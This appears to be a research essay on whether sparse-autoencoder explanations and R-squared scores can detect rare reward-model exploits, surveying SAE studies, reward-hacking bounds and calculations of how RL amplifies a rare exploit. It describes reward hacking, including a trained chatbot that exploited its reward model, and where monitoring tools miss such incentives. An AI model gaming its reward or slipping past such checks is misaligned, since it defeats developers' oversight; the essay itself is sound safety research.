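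Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, proves that in the limit this process ends with a dictionary that can have one feature per data point. He also derives a test of whether adding a feature could lower the loss. Another feature cannot help if the leftover error on every activation is at most λ in length. This condition does not depend on frequency, which agrees with the formula above, where p(a − λ)² is positive for any concept with a > λ, however rare. In theory, then, an SAE leaves out strong rare concepts only because it has too few features, though in practice training may also fail to find the best dictionary.

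Dorrell also shows that an optimal SAE can leave a concept in its error if the concept varies widely while each learned feature is off. If the concept only ever appears with a learned feature, as "labrador" appears only with "dog", the SAE must include some of it in that feature's direction, tilting "dog" towards "labrador". For a rare exploit the tilt would be small. If an exploit appeared only under headings, and in one of every 1,000 tokens there, the best direction for a headings feature would include about a thousandth of the exploit's strength, leaving nearly all of that strength in the error.

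Dorrell's conditions are necessary but not sufficient for an optimum, and he derives them for an idealised SAE without the limits of a real encoder. He also tested a real SAE for OpenAI's GPT-2 small. On the kind of text the SAE was trained on, none of 14 million feature pairs violated his pairwise condition, but he found violations on French, German and computer code. An SAE trained on one distribution of text may therefore fit badly after reinforcement learning changes what a model writes.

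### Evidence that frequency decides what an SAE learns

*Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) describes an early attempt by Anthropic researchers to apply SAEs to a large commercial model, Claude 3 Sonnet. They looked for features for particular chemical elements, cities, animals and foods, and found that the rarer a concept was, the larger a dictionary generally had to be to contain a matching feature. Their SAE with 34 million features had features for only about 60% of London's boroughs, although the model could list all of them and name dozens of streets in many.

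*Decoding Dark Matter* (Muhamed, Diab and Smith, 2024) recounts a rule of thumb from the same study that capturing a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens may take a billion features. In the running example, if an attempt has 500 tokens and the exploit takes up 10 of them, an exploit in 1 of 10,000 attempts occupies 2 tokens in every million. By this rule, capturing it may take a dictionary of about 500,000 features, and researchers have trained much larger ones. But this estimate assumes that the SAE is trained on the base policy's own attempts. The exploit might never occur in ordinary web text.

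Nobody has a complete list of the concepts in a real language model, so Korznikov and colleagues built artificial activations from 3,200 known features. Each activation had 100 numbers and combined 20 features on average. They trained four SAE designs with 3,200 features each and compared the learned directions with the true ones.

When all the true features were equally frequent, a TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of them. When frequencies ranged from about 3 in a million to 6 in 100, it recovered 43%, and the other three SAE designs recovered 7–9%. All four explained about 71% of the variance and recovered almost exclusively the most frequent features. The TopK result is the most informative because the number of features and their average activity were the same in both settings, which suggests that unequal frequencies caused the drop.

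In the distribution that Korznikov and colleagues chose, about 35% of the true features appeared in fewer than 1 in 10,000 activations. Together these features contributed about 0.15% of the variance, while the most frequent 9% contributed nearly 60%. An SAE could therefore lose more than a thousand rare features, and the variance explained would fall by less than 0.2 percentage points.

Other common measures don't fill this gap. Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary SAEs on real activations with versions that had some parts held at or near random values. The constrained versions scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for ordinary SAEs, and 0.73 against 0.72 on a test of whether editing features changes the model's answers as intended. One constrained version could still move each direction some way from its random start, so calling it "random" understates what it learned. Still,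 a good score on these tests is weak evidence that an SAE has found the concepts the model uses. *Reconstruction Converges Before Decoder Reproducibility in Sparse Autoencoders* adds that, when computing power is limited, reconstruction error can stop improving before runs with different random seeds agree on the features. It treats reproducibility as a separate measurement, which seems wise for anyone relying on a single feature.

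### What the error consists of

Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, studied reconstruction error in publicly available SAEs for the open models Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. They ran 300 passages of 1,024 tokens through the models and dropped the first 200 tokens of each, which are easier for SAEs to reconstruct, leaving about 247,000 activations. They fitted regressions on 150,000 activations and tested them on the remaining 97,000.

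They wanted to know how much of the error, e = x − x̂, a simple linear calculation could predict from the original activation. They found the matrix B that makes Bx as close as possible to e, which splits the error into two parts:

linear error = Bx

nonlinear error = e − Bx

If an SAE ignores a direction entirely, the error in that direction equals the activation's component there, and B can reproduce it exactly. A large linear part therefore suggests that the SAE is missing whole directions. Depending on the SAE, the linear part accounted for between 15% and 72% of the error's variance, typically about half. The size of the error was easier to predict, with a weighted sum of the numbers in x explaining between 70% and 95% of the variance in its squared length.

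In middle layers, with the number of active features fixed, the linear part of the error shrank as dictionaries grew, while the nonlinear part stayed about the same size. Engels and colleagues conclude that the features a larger SAE adds must come from the linear part. They also trained a separate SAE on each part of the error. The SAE for the linear part left 54% of the variance unexplained, and the one for the nonlinear part left 59%. The features from the linear part were also about 5 percentage points more interpretable. These differences are consistent with the linear part containing more undiscovered features, but they are small.

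Larger SAEs also tended to fail on the same tokens as smaller ones, even though their overall error was lower. To test this, Engels and colleagues multiplied a small SAE's squared error on each token by a single constant and used the result to predict a larger SAE's squared error. The predictions were accurate, though less so as the difference in size grew. An auditor can therefore use a small SAE, which takes less compute, to find many of the tokens that a large one will reconstruct badly.

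Both parts of the error affect what the model predicts, even though the nonlinear part probably contains fewer ordinary features. Engels and colleagues added each part back to the reconstruction separately and measured how much of the lost performance returned. Each part restored performance roughly in proportion to its size, though the linear part may have restored slightly more. A better method for computing the code reduced the total unexplained variance by 3–5% but left the nonlinear part almost unchanged.

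A rare exploit would most likely be in the linear part, if the model represents it as a direction and the SAE has no feature for it. But these regressions couldn't show whether it was there. A concept in 1 of 10,000 tokens would occur about 15 times in the data used to fit the regression and 10 times in the data used to test it. How well B predicted those few errors would barely affect R squared.

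### Are the errors unusually harmful?

In 2024, Wes Gurnee reported that SAE reconstruction errors change a model's predictions more than random errors of the same size. Gurnee replaced activations in GPT-2 small with their SAE reconstructions and measured the KL divergence between the original and new predictions, then repeated the test after moving each activation the same distance in a random direction. The KL divergence was about two to four and a half times as large with the reconstructions. Gurnee called the errors pathological because minimising reconstruction error seemed to leave behind errors that mattered more than random ones.

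Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, confirmed the measurement but questioned the baseline. Real activations vary much more in some directions than in others. A purely random direction ignores this, so it may point mostly in directions the model is insensitive to. They proposed instead to move each activation along the difference between two others, either real or randomly generated with the same pattern of variation as real ones. On about 2 million tokens, these movements usually changed the predictions about as much as the SAE errors did.

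Lee and Heimersheim also corrected a mistake in an earlier baseline, in which the direction of movement included the negative of the activation being changed. This made the comparison unfair, because removing part of the original activation does extra damage. The new result varies considerably between layers. The match is close at layer 6, but Lee and Heimersheim don't explain the differences at other layers.

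The new baseline removes most of the reason to think that SAE errors are especially harmful, but it doesn't show that they are harmless. If activations are sums of features, the difference between two real activations is a mixture of real features. An error that changes predictions as much as such a mixture does therefore matters about as much as the model's ordinary features. Both comparisons also rely mainly on averages, which barely change when damage is rare.

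### Attempts to recover rare concepts

One remedy is to train the SAE on text where the concept is more common. O'Neill and colleagues trained SAEs on activations from two Gemma 2 models, using about 50 million tokens of medical questions and answers. On medical text, these SAEs consistently explained about 15–20% more variance than general-purpose SAEs for the same models, and the linear part of their error was smaller. They also learned features for specific medical concepts such as infectious mononucleosis.

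Specialisation raises p in the formula. If a concept occurs once in 10 million tokens of general text and once in 10,000 tokens of medical text, its value to the SAE rises a thousandfold. The drawback is that someone has to choose the domain. A hospital can easily choose medicine, but someone looking for an unknown exploit doesn't know which domain it is in. For a reward model, one could at least train the SAE on the base policy's attempts at the training tasks instead of on web text.

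Muhamed and colleagues partly automated the choice of domain. They started with a small sample of relevant text, used a search model to retrieve similar passages from a large corpus, and continued training a general SAE on those passages. For physics, this expanded a sample of 9,200 tokens to 13.9 million. The specialised SAE had features for a larger share of rare physics words than an SAE given extra training on the whole corpus.

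They also tested whether a specialised SAE was more useful for removing an unwanted pattern from a classifier. The classifier had learned to distinguish professors from nurses using only biographies of male professors and female nurses, so it relied on gender. Removing gender-related features with a general SAE raised its accuracy on the worst-performing group from 24.4% to 76.0%, while the specialised SAE raised it to 88.5%. After the researchers retrained the edited classifiers, accuracy was 89.0% with the general SAE and 89.5% with the specialised one, so most of the advantage disappeared.

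Their other remedy changes the loss instead of the data. An ordinary SAE minimises the average of the losses L₁, …, L_N on N tokens. Muhamed and colleagues minimise a tilted loss,

(1/t) · log[(e^(tL₁) + … + e^(tL_N)) / N],

where a larger t gives more influence to the tokens with the largest losses. Each token's influence on training is proportional to e^(tL). Suppose 9,999 tokens have a loss of 1 and a single unusual token has a loss of 6. With the ordinary average, the unusual token has 0.01% of the influence. With t = 1 it has 1.5%, and with t = 2 it has 69%. The mathematics resembles the formula for the ideal trained policy, but here the exponent contains a reconstruction loss instead of a reward.

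On a very small language model, the tilted loss reduced the error on rare tokens and slightly raised the average error. An analyst who chose between SAEs by variance explained alone might therefore prefer the one that represents rare concepts worse. In the physics experiments, stronger tilting gave a larger share of the features to rare words. The resulting features also tended to be broader, which Muhamed and colleagues describe as trading precision for recall.

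Tilting cannot help with a concept that is absent from the data. Muhamed and colleagues trained their specialised SAEs on batches of 4,096 tokens, and about two thirds of such batches would contain no example of a concept that occurs once in 10,000 tokens. Tilting also gives more weight to concepts that are hard to reconstruct, whether or not they earn reward, so an exploit that moves the activation only slightly would get little extra weight at moderate values of t. Muhamed and colleagues add that high values of t can make training unstable, and that retrieval depends on starting with a representative sample.

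Other researchers have tried to make better use of the features that an SAE already has. Some features stop activating during training, and resampling restarts them in directions taken from the current reconstruction error. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) compares several such methods on data with 16,384 known features, divided into five groups by frequency. Resampling and extra loss terms improved recovery even in the rarest group, and the paper's own method, BeFOND, recovered more in every group. These gains suggest that present SAEs miss some rare concepts because of how researchers train them. But the SAE in this comparison had exactly as many features as the data, and nobody knows how many features a real language model has.

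### Tests on safety-relevant information

The research so far concerns concepts in general. To see whether SAEs preserve information that matters for safety, researchers have compared them with linear probes. A linear probe is a classifier that calculates a weighted sum of the numbers in an activation. Unlike an SAE, it needs labelled examples of what it should detect.

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested how well each method could detect harmful requests to Gemma 2 9B. They trained the probes on 4,046 prompts, including some jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's refusals. They tested them on 3,850 prompts from other sources, including jailbreaks that were not in the training set. They expected SAE features to work better on the unfamiliar prompts, because a few meaningful features should be less likely to pick up accidental patterns.

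The linear probe on the raw activations had an AUC above 0.999 on the unfamiliar prompts. A probe that used a single SAE feature could not fit the training data well. Probes with about 20 features fit it well but did clearly worse than the linear probe on unfamiliar prompts. Training the SAEs further on conversations closed about half of the gap.

They also trained linear probes on the reconstructions, which tests more directly what the error contains. The table shows how much worse these probes performed than a probe trained on the raw activations.

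| SAE | Training prompts | Similar test prompts | Unfamiliar prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| General-purpose | 0.00087 | 0.0018 | 0.048 |
| Further trained on conversations | 0.0013 | 0.0024 | 0.039 |

For the general-purpose SAE, the loss was about 27 times as large on unfamiliar prompts as on prompts like those in the training set. Smith and colleagues conclude that the reconstruction discards relevant information. The loss would have seemed negligible if they had tested only on the familiar kind of prompt. This result comes closest to the worry about rare incentives, but harmful requests were not rare in the experiment, and the probes measured information the model represented about a prompt, not what a reward encouraged.

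Other comparisons mostly agree. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, found that simple methods could match SAEs even at finding accidental patterns in datasets, where SAEs had looked promising. Their summary, *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, warns that reconstruction loss may be a poor guide to usefulness on practical tasks. Smith and colleagues also cite work by Apollo Research in which linear probes detected deception better than SAE probes, but they mention an Anthropic study of biological misuse in which SAEs had a slight advantage when the classifier used each feature's highest value anywhere in the prompt.

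Smith and colleagues lowered the priority of SAE research but did not call SAEs useless. They had used an SAE to discover that all the questions in their data were harmless and all the harmful prompts were instructions, so a probe could have scored well by detecting question marks. They fixed this before running the comparison, and the fix also helped the linear probe. *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (2025) argues for this exploratory role.

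This seems the right defence of SAEs here. Nobody can label examples of an exploit that nobody has noticed, so a linear probe is not an alternative at that stage. However, the defence applies only to unknown concepts that the SAE has learned, and those are mostly the common ones. Smith and colleagues also recommend weighting a feature's interpretability by how often it is active. That makes sense for judging how much of ordinary text an SAE makes understandable, but it gives almost no weight to a clear feature that appears once in 10,000 tokens.

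The size of the error may be useful even when its content is a mystery. Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *At the Edge of Understanding*, found that unusual inputs, including jailbreaks and text with spelling mistakes, activate more SAE features and often have larger reconstruction errors. They combine the two signs in one score:

‖x − x̂‖² / s + Σ zᵢ · log[(1 − pᵢ)/pᵢ]

Here s is the median squared error on the training data, and pᵢ is how often feature i is active in that data. A feature with strength 1 that is active in 1 of 10 examples adds 2.2 to the score, and one that is active in 1 of 10,000 adds 9.2. An input can therefore score high either because the SAE reconstructs it badly or because it activates rare features. A high score shows only that an attempt is unusual, and most unusual attempts will not be exploits.

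None of these studies found a dangerous incentive in an SAE's reconstruction error, and none looked for one in a reward model. There is good evidence that SAEs miss rare concepts and some evidence that they lose safety-relevant information. It is still an inference that the lost information includes incentives that training could amplify.

For a standard reward model, it is an inference that researchers could check. Since the score is a weighted sum of the final activation, with weights w, replacing the activation with its reconstruction changes the score by exactly

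r(x) − r(x̂) = w · (x − x̂).

In the running example, suppose the SAE reconstructed everything perfectly except the direction responsible for the exploit's 5 points. The reconstructed scores would explain about 99.75% of the variance in reward. But they would differ from the reward by about 5 on each attempt with the exploit and by close to zero on every other attempt.

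## Calculating what training can do with the unexplained part

The importance of a 5-point error on one attempt in 10,000 depends on how often the trained policy makes that kind of attempt. We can calculate this exactly for the running example if we assume that ordinary quality follows a normal distribution and that the exploit is equally likely at every level of quality. The explanation under test predicts ordinary quality perfectly and leaves out the exploit.

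### From one attempt in 10,000 to two in three

Let the exploit's frequency before training be p. The exploit adds 0.0025 to the variance of the reward, so the explanation has an R squared of 99.75%. If a researcher measures R squared on only 1,000 attempts, there is a 90% chance that none of them contains the exploit, in which case the measured R squared is 100%.

Recall that the ideal policy under a KL penalty reweights each attempt by e^(reward/β). An attempt with the exploit earns 5 points more than one of equal quality without it, so training multiplies the odds of the exploit by e^(5/β), and its new frequency is

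q = p · e^(5/β) / (1 − p + p · e^(5/β)).

At β = 1, the odds of the exploit rise 148-fold, and it appears in 1.5% of attempts. Halving β to 0.5 squares the multiplier, so the odds rise 22,026-fold and the exploit appears in 69% of attempts. A modest change in the penalty can therefore turn a rare exploit into the policy's main behaviour. β must be interpreted relative to the scale of the reward, because doubling every score has the same effect as halving β. Here, the reward is measured in standard deviations of ordinary quality.

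The table repeats the calculation for exploits that are more or less rare but always add 5 points.

| Frequency before training | Share of reward variance | β at which half of attempts contain it | Frequency at β = 0.5 | Frequency at β = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 20% | 1.09 | 99.6% | over 99.99% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.25% | 0.54 | 69% | 99.998% |
| 1 in 1 million | 0.0025% | 0.36 | 2.2% | 99.8% |
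| 1 in 100 million | 0.000025% | 0.27 | 0.02% | 83% |

The share of variance falls in proportion to p. The pressure toward reward, 1/β, that lets the exploit take over half of all attempts is about ln(1/p)/5, which grows very slowly. An exploit at one in a million contributes a hundredth as much variance as one at 1 in 10,000, but it needs only 50% more pressure. Rarity does give some protection at a fixed β, as the fourth column shows. But a developer who relaxes the penalty from 0.5 to 0.25 loses nearly all of it. (Best-of-n selection and heavy-tailed errors follow different arithmetic.)

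The bonus has been 5 so far, but an R squared of 99.75% doesn't by itself rule out a larger one. An exploit that appears in one in a million attempts before training and adds 50 points would also contribute 0.0025 to the variance. It would make up over half of all attempts at β = 3.6, a penalty almost seven times as heavy as the 0.54 in the table. For a given amount of unexplained variance, then, the rarest exploit is the most dangerous. A known limit on the score also limits the bonus. A judge that marks from 1 to 10 can't add 50 standard deviations, but a reward model's output usually has no fixed maximum.

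### R squared on the trained policy's attempts

An analyst can score the same explanation again on attempts by the trained policy. At β = 0.5, the ideal policy raises average quality by 2 points and leaves its variance at 1. The exploit now adds 25 × 0.69 × 0.31, or about 5.4, to the variance of the reward, for a total of about 6.4. If the analyst refits the explanation's constant term, R squared is 1/6.4, or 16%. If the constant stays as it was before training, the explanation underestimates most rewards by 5 points and predicts them much less accurately than the average reward would.

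| β | Exploit frequency | R² with the constant refitted | R² with the original constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.01% | 99.75% | 99.75% |
| 1 | 1.5% | 74% | 73% |
| 0.5 | 69% | 16% | −170% |
| 0.25 | 99.998% | 99.95% | −2,400% |

In the last row, nearly every attempt includes the exploit, so the exploit causes almost no difference in reward between attempts, and the refitted constant absorbs its 5 points. An analyst who fitted a new explanation to the finished model would therefore get an almost perfect score, even though the policy exploits its reward in nearly every attempt. The analyst can avoid this mistake by saving the explanation fitted before training, applying it unchanged to later attempts, and tracking both the average and the variance of the unexplained part.

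### A bound for any pair of rewards

Laidlaw and colleagues proved an inequality that generalises the example. Let r be the correlation between the proxy reward and the true reward on the base policy's attempts, and measure each reward in its own standard deviations on those attempts. For any trained policy π that does only things the base policy π₀ could do,

true gain ≥ (1/r) · [proxy gain − √((1 − r²) · χ²)].

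Each gain is the trained policy's average minus the base policy's. The factor 1 − r² is the share of the proxy's variance that a linear prediction from the true reward leaves unexplained, and χ² is the chi-squared divergence of the trained policy from the base policy. The true reward must have improved if the proxy gain is larger than the square root, but it may have fallen if the proxy gain is smaller.

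The proof uses nothing about the two rewards except their correlation on the base policy's attempts, so an explanation's predictions can take the place of the true reward. Let e be the unexplained part, in standard deviations of the reward, with an average of zero before training. Its average after training is then

Σ π(y) · e(y) = Σ π₀(y) · e(y) · [π(y)/π₀(y) − 1].

The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality states that the average of a product is never larger than the product of the two root-mean-squares. Under the base policy, the mean square of e is 1 − R², and the mean square of π/π₀ − 1 is χ². Therefore

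average unexplained part after training ≤ √((1 − R²) · χ²).

How much the unexplained share of variance matters depends on how far training moves the policy, which χ² measures. If χ² is large enough, any nonzero share can be important.

In the running example at β = 0.5, counting only the exploit's change in frequency,

χ² = (q − p)² / (p(1 − p)) ≈ 4,700,

while the KL divergence is 5.7. The exploit has become about 6,900 times as common, but the logarithm of that ratio, which is what enters KL, is only 8.8. Multiplying 4,700 by the unexplained share of 0.0025 gives 11.8, whose square root is 3.4. The actual increase in reward from the exploit is 5 × 0.69, which is also 3.4. The bound is exact here because the unexplained part and the change in the policy both depend only on whether an attempt contains the exploit. None of those 3.4 points is an improvement in quality.

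The bound is loose if the policy has also changed in harmless ways. The ideal policy at β = 0.5 also raises average quality by 2 points, and including this change makes χ² about 258,000. The formula then allows the average unexplained part to reach 25 standard deviations, although it is still 3.4. Applied to the true reward, the theorem guarantees only that quality has fallen by at most about 20 standard deviations, when it has risen by 2.

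### When variance explained is a sound guide

The bound is also the best argument for trusting a high R squared. If the developers keep χ² at or below 1 and an explanation has an R squared of 99.75%, the unexplained part can add at most 0.05 standard deviations to the average reward. This holds whatever the unexplained part contains, so nobody has to find the exploit first. A limit on the KL divergence gives much less protection because it allows a much higher maximum exploit frequency.

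| Limit | Exploit at 1 in 10,000 before training | Exploit at 1 in 1 million before training |
|---|---|---|
| KL divergence of 1 | 16% | 9.5% |
| χ² of 1 | 1.0% | 0.1% |

A χ² limit of 1 lets training raise average quality by only 0.83 standard deviations, and raising it by 2 requires a limit of 54. Developers who want large improvements from reinforcement learning will not accept a limit of 1, and without it, their R squared on the base policy's attempts guarantees little. The bound also applies to reward rather than harm. An exploit in 1% of attempts adds only 0.05 to the average reward, but 1% is far too often if the exploit deletes a user's files.

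### Low average error with and without a KL penalty

A reward model can fail in a similar way even if it predicts its training data well. In *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2025, Lukas and five co-authors study when a low average error guarantees a good policy. They measure a policy by its regret, which is 0 for the best possible policy under the true reward and 1 for the worst. They call a training distribution safe if every reward model with an average error below some threshold leads to a policy with acceptably low regret.

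Their first result sounds reassuring. If the training distribution gives every combination of situation and action some probability, it is safe for a small enough error. But the error that their formula certifies as safe is at most

0.71 × (probability of the rarest combination) × (acceptable regret),

as a share of the reward's range, and they prove that the formula can't be improved by more than a factor of √2. If the rarest combination were the exploit in the running example and the acceptable regret were 0.1, the average error would have to stay below 7 millionths of the range. Most possible answers from a language model are far rarer than 1 in 10,000.

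Conversely, suppose a bad policy uses only combinations that make up less than a share ε of the training data. A reward model can give these combinations the highest reward, be correct everywhere else, and still have an average error below ε. Lukas gives the example of a chatbot trained to refuse dangerous requests. It could give a harmful answer in many styles, such as replacing every space with a cat emoji, and the training data can't cover them all. A reward model could wrongly favour one of these styles with hardly any increase in error.

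A KL penalty does not remove the problem. The paper proves this for reward models trained on human comparisons of the base policy's answers. If every prompt has some bad answer that the base policy is sufficiently unlikely to give, there is a reward model whose predictions are accurate on average but whose ideal policy is still bad. Comparisons are especially weak evidence about the size of a reward. An answer that scores 5 points higher than another should already be preferred nearly every time, so a 50-point lead barely changes the prediction. But the ideal policy multiplies the base policy's odds of giving the higher-scoring answer rather than the other by e^(5/β) for a 5-point lead and by e^(50/β) for a 50-point lead.

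These worst-case results prove that a harmful reward model with low error exists, but they don't establish how likely training is to produce it. Lukas expects deep learning to do better than the worst case and calls the results weak evidence that present techniques are not ready for high-stakes uses. That seems right. The results matter for judging a variance score because they show that a low average error can't by itself rule out a rare incentive, even with a KL penalty.

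### Penalising chi-squared divergence in practice

Laidlaw and colleagues turned their inequality into a training method. Instead of the proxy reward alone, the policy maximises

average proxy reward − λ√χ², where λ = σ√(1 − r²)

and σ is the standard deviation of the proxy on the base policy's attempts. In the running example, λ is 0.05. If only the exploit's frequency changes, the penalty cancels the gain from the exploit exactly, at every frequency, so a slightly larger λ would make the exploit unprofitable.

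For tasks with many steps, Laidlaw and colleagues compute χ² over the situations and actions that a policy visits, instead of comparing its choices one at a time, because small differences can add up. In their simulation of a diabetes patient, the proxy reward penalizes the cost of insulin. A policy that gives slightly less insulin at each step makes almost the same choices as the base policy, but the patient's glucose ends up far outside the healthy range. They prove that in such tasks no penalty on the choices alone can guarantee an improvement in the true reward.

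They tested the method in five environments. The first two were the traffic simulation and the diabetes patient. The third was a pandemic simulation whose proxy ignores the political cost of some restrictions. In the fourth, a robot waters tomatoes on a small grid but gets extra proxy reward for standing in a sprinkler, from which all the tomatoes appear watered. The fifth was a chatbot with 1.4 billion parameters, trained on the scores of a small reward model, with the scores of a much larger reward model used as the true reward. The table gives each policy's median true reward over five runs, and higher is better in every row.

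| Environment | Base policy | Proxy with no penalty | KL penalty on choices | χ² penalty on situations and actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.4 | −1.33 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic | −12.3 | −29.6 | −12.2 | −11.2 |
| Glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599 | −73.4 | −47.6 |
| Chatbot | 16.4 | 9.2 | 16.8 | 16.9 |
| Tomatoes | 5.9 | 2.4 | 6.3 | 9.2 |

Without a penalty, the policy did worse than the base policy everywhere. The χ² penalty did best of the four in every row, but part of its advantage came from measuring where the policy ends up. A KL penalty on visited situations and actions reached −48.9 in the glucose simulation, almost as good as χ², and a KL penalty on visited situations alone reached −10.2 in the pandemic simulation, better than χ².

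Because the chatbot gives one answer per prompt, penalising its choices is equivalent to penalising the situations it visits, so the comparison isolates the effect of χ². The median difference between the two methods was small, but their individual runs differed more. When another language model compared the trained chatbots' answers with the base policy's, the five chatbots trained with χ² won between 52% and 54% of the time. Four of the KL runs had similar results, but the fifth had learned to exploit its reward model and won only 12% of the time. Five runs are few, but a method that usually works and occasionally fails badly is what one would expect if the KL penalty is too small for behaviour that was once rare.

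Each entry in the table uses the penalty strength that gave the highest true reward, which a developer could not know in advance. Laidlaw and colleagues also prove that, for any correlation below 1, there are tasks where a better policy exists but the guarantee's lower bound never rises above zero. In their simulations, the penalty on a single attempt sometimes grew out of control, so they capped it, tightly in some environments and very loosely in others. A tight cap stops the penalty from growing in exactly the cases where χ² should penalize more than KL.

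### Training against the worst reward

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, objected that Laidlaw's method gives only a weak guarantee against the worst reward consistent with the evidence. They consider every possible true reward that has correlation r with the proxy on the base policy's attempts, and train the policy to do as well as possible under the least favourable one. With both rewards standardised, the worst case for a given policy is

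r · (proxy gain) − √(1 − r²) · √(χ² − (proxy gain)²).

The quantities are the same as before. The new term under the second root accounts for policy movement that has raised the proxy reward. In the running example, when only the exploit's frequency changes, both formulas give zero, which is the true gain in quality.

In the same environments, the new method usually had a much better worst case than Laidlaw's method. In the glucose simulation, with r set to 0.9, its worst-case reward was 1.7 standard deviations below the base policy's average, compared with 27.5 below for Laidlaw's. For the chatbot, with r set to 0.4, it was 0.1 below, compared with 1.8 for Laidlaw's. Under the actual true reward, the new method did better in the pandemic and glucose simulations but worse in the other three environments.

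Both methods estimate the ratio π/π₀ with a discriminator, a network trained to tell the trained policy's attempts from the base policy's. Liu and colleagues found that the earlier experiments had trained this network too little. In the tomato environment, training it longer reduced the share of time that the policy spent in combinations missing from a large sample of the base policy's behaviour from about 2.5 in 10,000 to 0.3 in 10,000. In the pandemic and glucose simulations, the network never flagged any such combinations, and Liu and colleagues suspect that it may be unable to detect rare events. The χ² penalty is strong against rare behaviour only if we can measure how rare the behaviour was, which is hard.

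The other finding concerns r, which nobody knows if the true reward is unknown. A higher r weakens the penalty. In the traffic simulation, a policy trained with r = 0.9 had a worst case of about −9,300 when evaluated with r = 0.9, while a policy trained with r = 0.3 scored −22 in the same evaluation. In theory the first policy should have done at least as well, since it was trained on exactly the objective that the evaluation measured, so the failure must come from the training or the estimated ratios. This result suggests caution about relaxing a penalty merely because the proxy fits well on ordinary attempts. Applying the formula to an explanation is easier because the R squared of an explanation can be measured, though only as well as the sample represents rare attempts.

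### How training finds an exploit, and how long it takes

These calculations describe where training could end up, but the case against the worry is stronger when we consider how training gets there. A policy learns from attempts it has made, so an exploit that never occurs during training earns no reward and never becomes more common. A run of a million attempts would contain about 100 examples of an exploit that occurs once in 10,000 attempts. If the frequency stayed at one in 100 million, the run would have a 99% chance of containing no examples, even though the formula for the ideal policy gives this exploit 83% of attempts at β = 0.25.

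The same limit applies to useful behaviour. Davis and Recht (2025) point out in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* that no variant of the usual training methods can make progress if the model never produces a correct answer and nobody supplies one. This limit protects against exploits that the model cannot produce. It gives less protection against an exploit made of familiar steps, since training may reward those steps separately and make the full sequence more likely before it has ever occurred.

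Even an exploit that does occur may spread slowly. Consider a policy with only one choice, whether to use the exploit, and one adjustable number θ, the logarithm of the odds of using it. The average reward from the exploit is bq, where b is the bonus and q the current frequency. Plain policy-gradient training changes θ in proportion to the slope of the average reward:

rate of change of θ = b · q(1 − q).

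The exploit's contribution to reward variance is b² · q(1 − q), so this rate is that contribution divided by b. The variance share that looked misleading is therefore a good guide to what plain gradient training will do first. Solving the equation shows that the exploit takes about 1/(pb) units of time to grow from a fraction p of attempts to half of them. With b = 5, this is 2,000 units for an exploit that starts at 1 in 10,000 attempts and 200,000 for one that starts at 1 in a million.

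Natural gradient training divides the slope by q(1 − q), which corrects for how little a change in θ affects the policy when q is near 0. θ then grows at the constant rate b, and the time is ln(1/p)/b, or 1.8 and 2.8 units for the same two exploits. The two methods use different time units, so their times can be compared only by how much they grow as the exploit becomes rarer. Making the exploit 100 times as rare multiplies the time by 100 for the plain gradient and by 1.5 for the natural gradient.

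*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang et al., 2025) studies this slowness in language models. It proves that learning is slow if a reward model gives similar scores to all the answers a policy is likely to produce, however accurately it ranks them. The time needed for a given improvement is at least proportional to one over the cube root of the reward variance. The paper also proves that, with a suitable reward model and a simplified policy, this time is at most of the order of one over the initial probability of a good enough answer, which agrees with the calculation above.

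Their experiments used a language model with 2.8 billion parameters and several reward models. One reward model ranked every pair of answers correctly, but its scores had a variance of only 0.11. Another ranked 66% of pairs correctly on the model's own answers and had a variance of 0.63. Over the few passes through the data that developers normally use, training with the less accurate one raised the true reward faster. Across the reward models, the variance of scores on the starting policy's answers had a correlation of 0.98 with the gain in training reward after one pass.

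This evidence only partly supports the slow-learning reply. The theorem concerns the total variance of the reward, and in the running example ordinary quality supplies plenty of it. Showing that the exploit itself grows slowly therefore takes the calculation with one choice, which rests on stronger assumptions. Razin and colleagues also show that a reward model can have high variance for one starting policy and almost none for another. An exploit too rare for one model to learn may be easy for the next, so a variance score needs measuring again whenever the base policy changes.

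### Which methods are slow

Razin and colleagues consider natural gradient training impractical for large language models, because it requires inverting a matrix with as many rows and columns as the model has parameters. Learning might still not be slow, because other methods also differ from the plain gradient. Davis and Recht show that, for rewards of 0 or 1, several popular methods effectively maximise different increasing functions of q, the probability of earning the reward on a prompt.

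REINFORCE, the basic policy-gradient method, maximises q. GRPO, a common method for training reasoning models, samples a group of answers to each prompt, subtracts the group's average reward and divides by its standard deviation. This approximately maximises the arcsine of √q. Dividing by the variance instead roughly maximises the log-odds, log(q/(1 − q)). Rejection sampling, which trains only on the rewarded answers, approximately maximises log q.

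Combining these functions with the model of a single choice shows how rarity affects learning under each method. The table gives the time an exploit takes to reach half of all attempts when it is the only source of reward and the bonus is 1. Developers tune the step size separately for each method, so the useful comparison is along each row.

| Method | 1 in 10,000, very large groups | 1 in 1 million, very large groups | 1 in 10,000, groups of 16 |
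|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE | 10,000 | 1,000,000 | 10,000 |
| GRPO | 200 | 2,000 | 2,600 |
| Rejection sampling | 10 | 15 | 630 |
| GRPO divided by variance | 9 | 14 | 630 |

With very large groups, GRPO takes 10 times as long when the exploit is 100 times as rare, while the last two methods take only about 50% longer. In this simple case, dividing by the variance has exactly the same effect as using the natural gradient, but doesn't require inverting a matrix. So the reply that rare exploits are learned slowly is strong for REINFORCE, weaker for GRPO, and almost useless for the last two methods if the groups are large enough to contain the exploit regularly.

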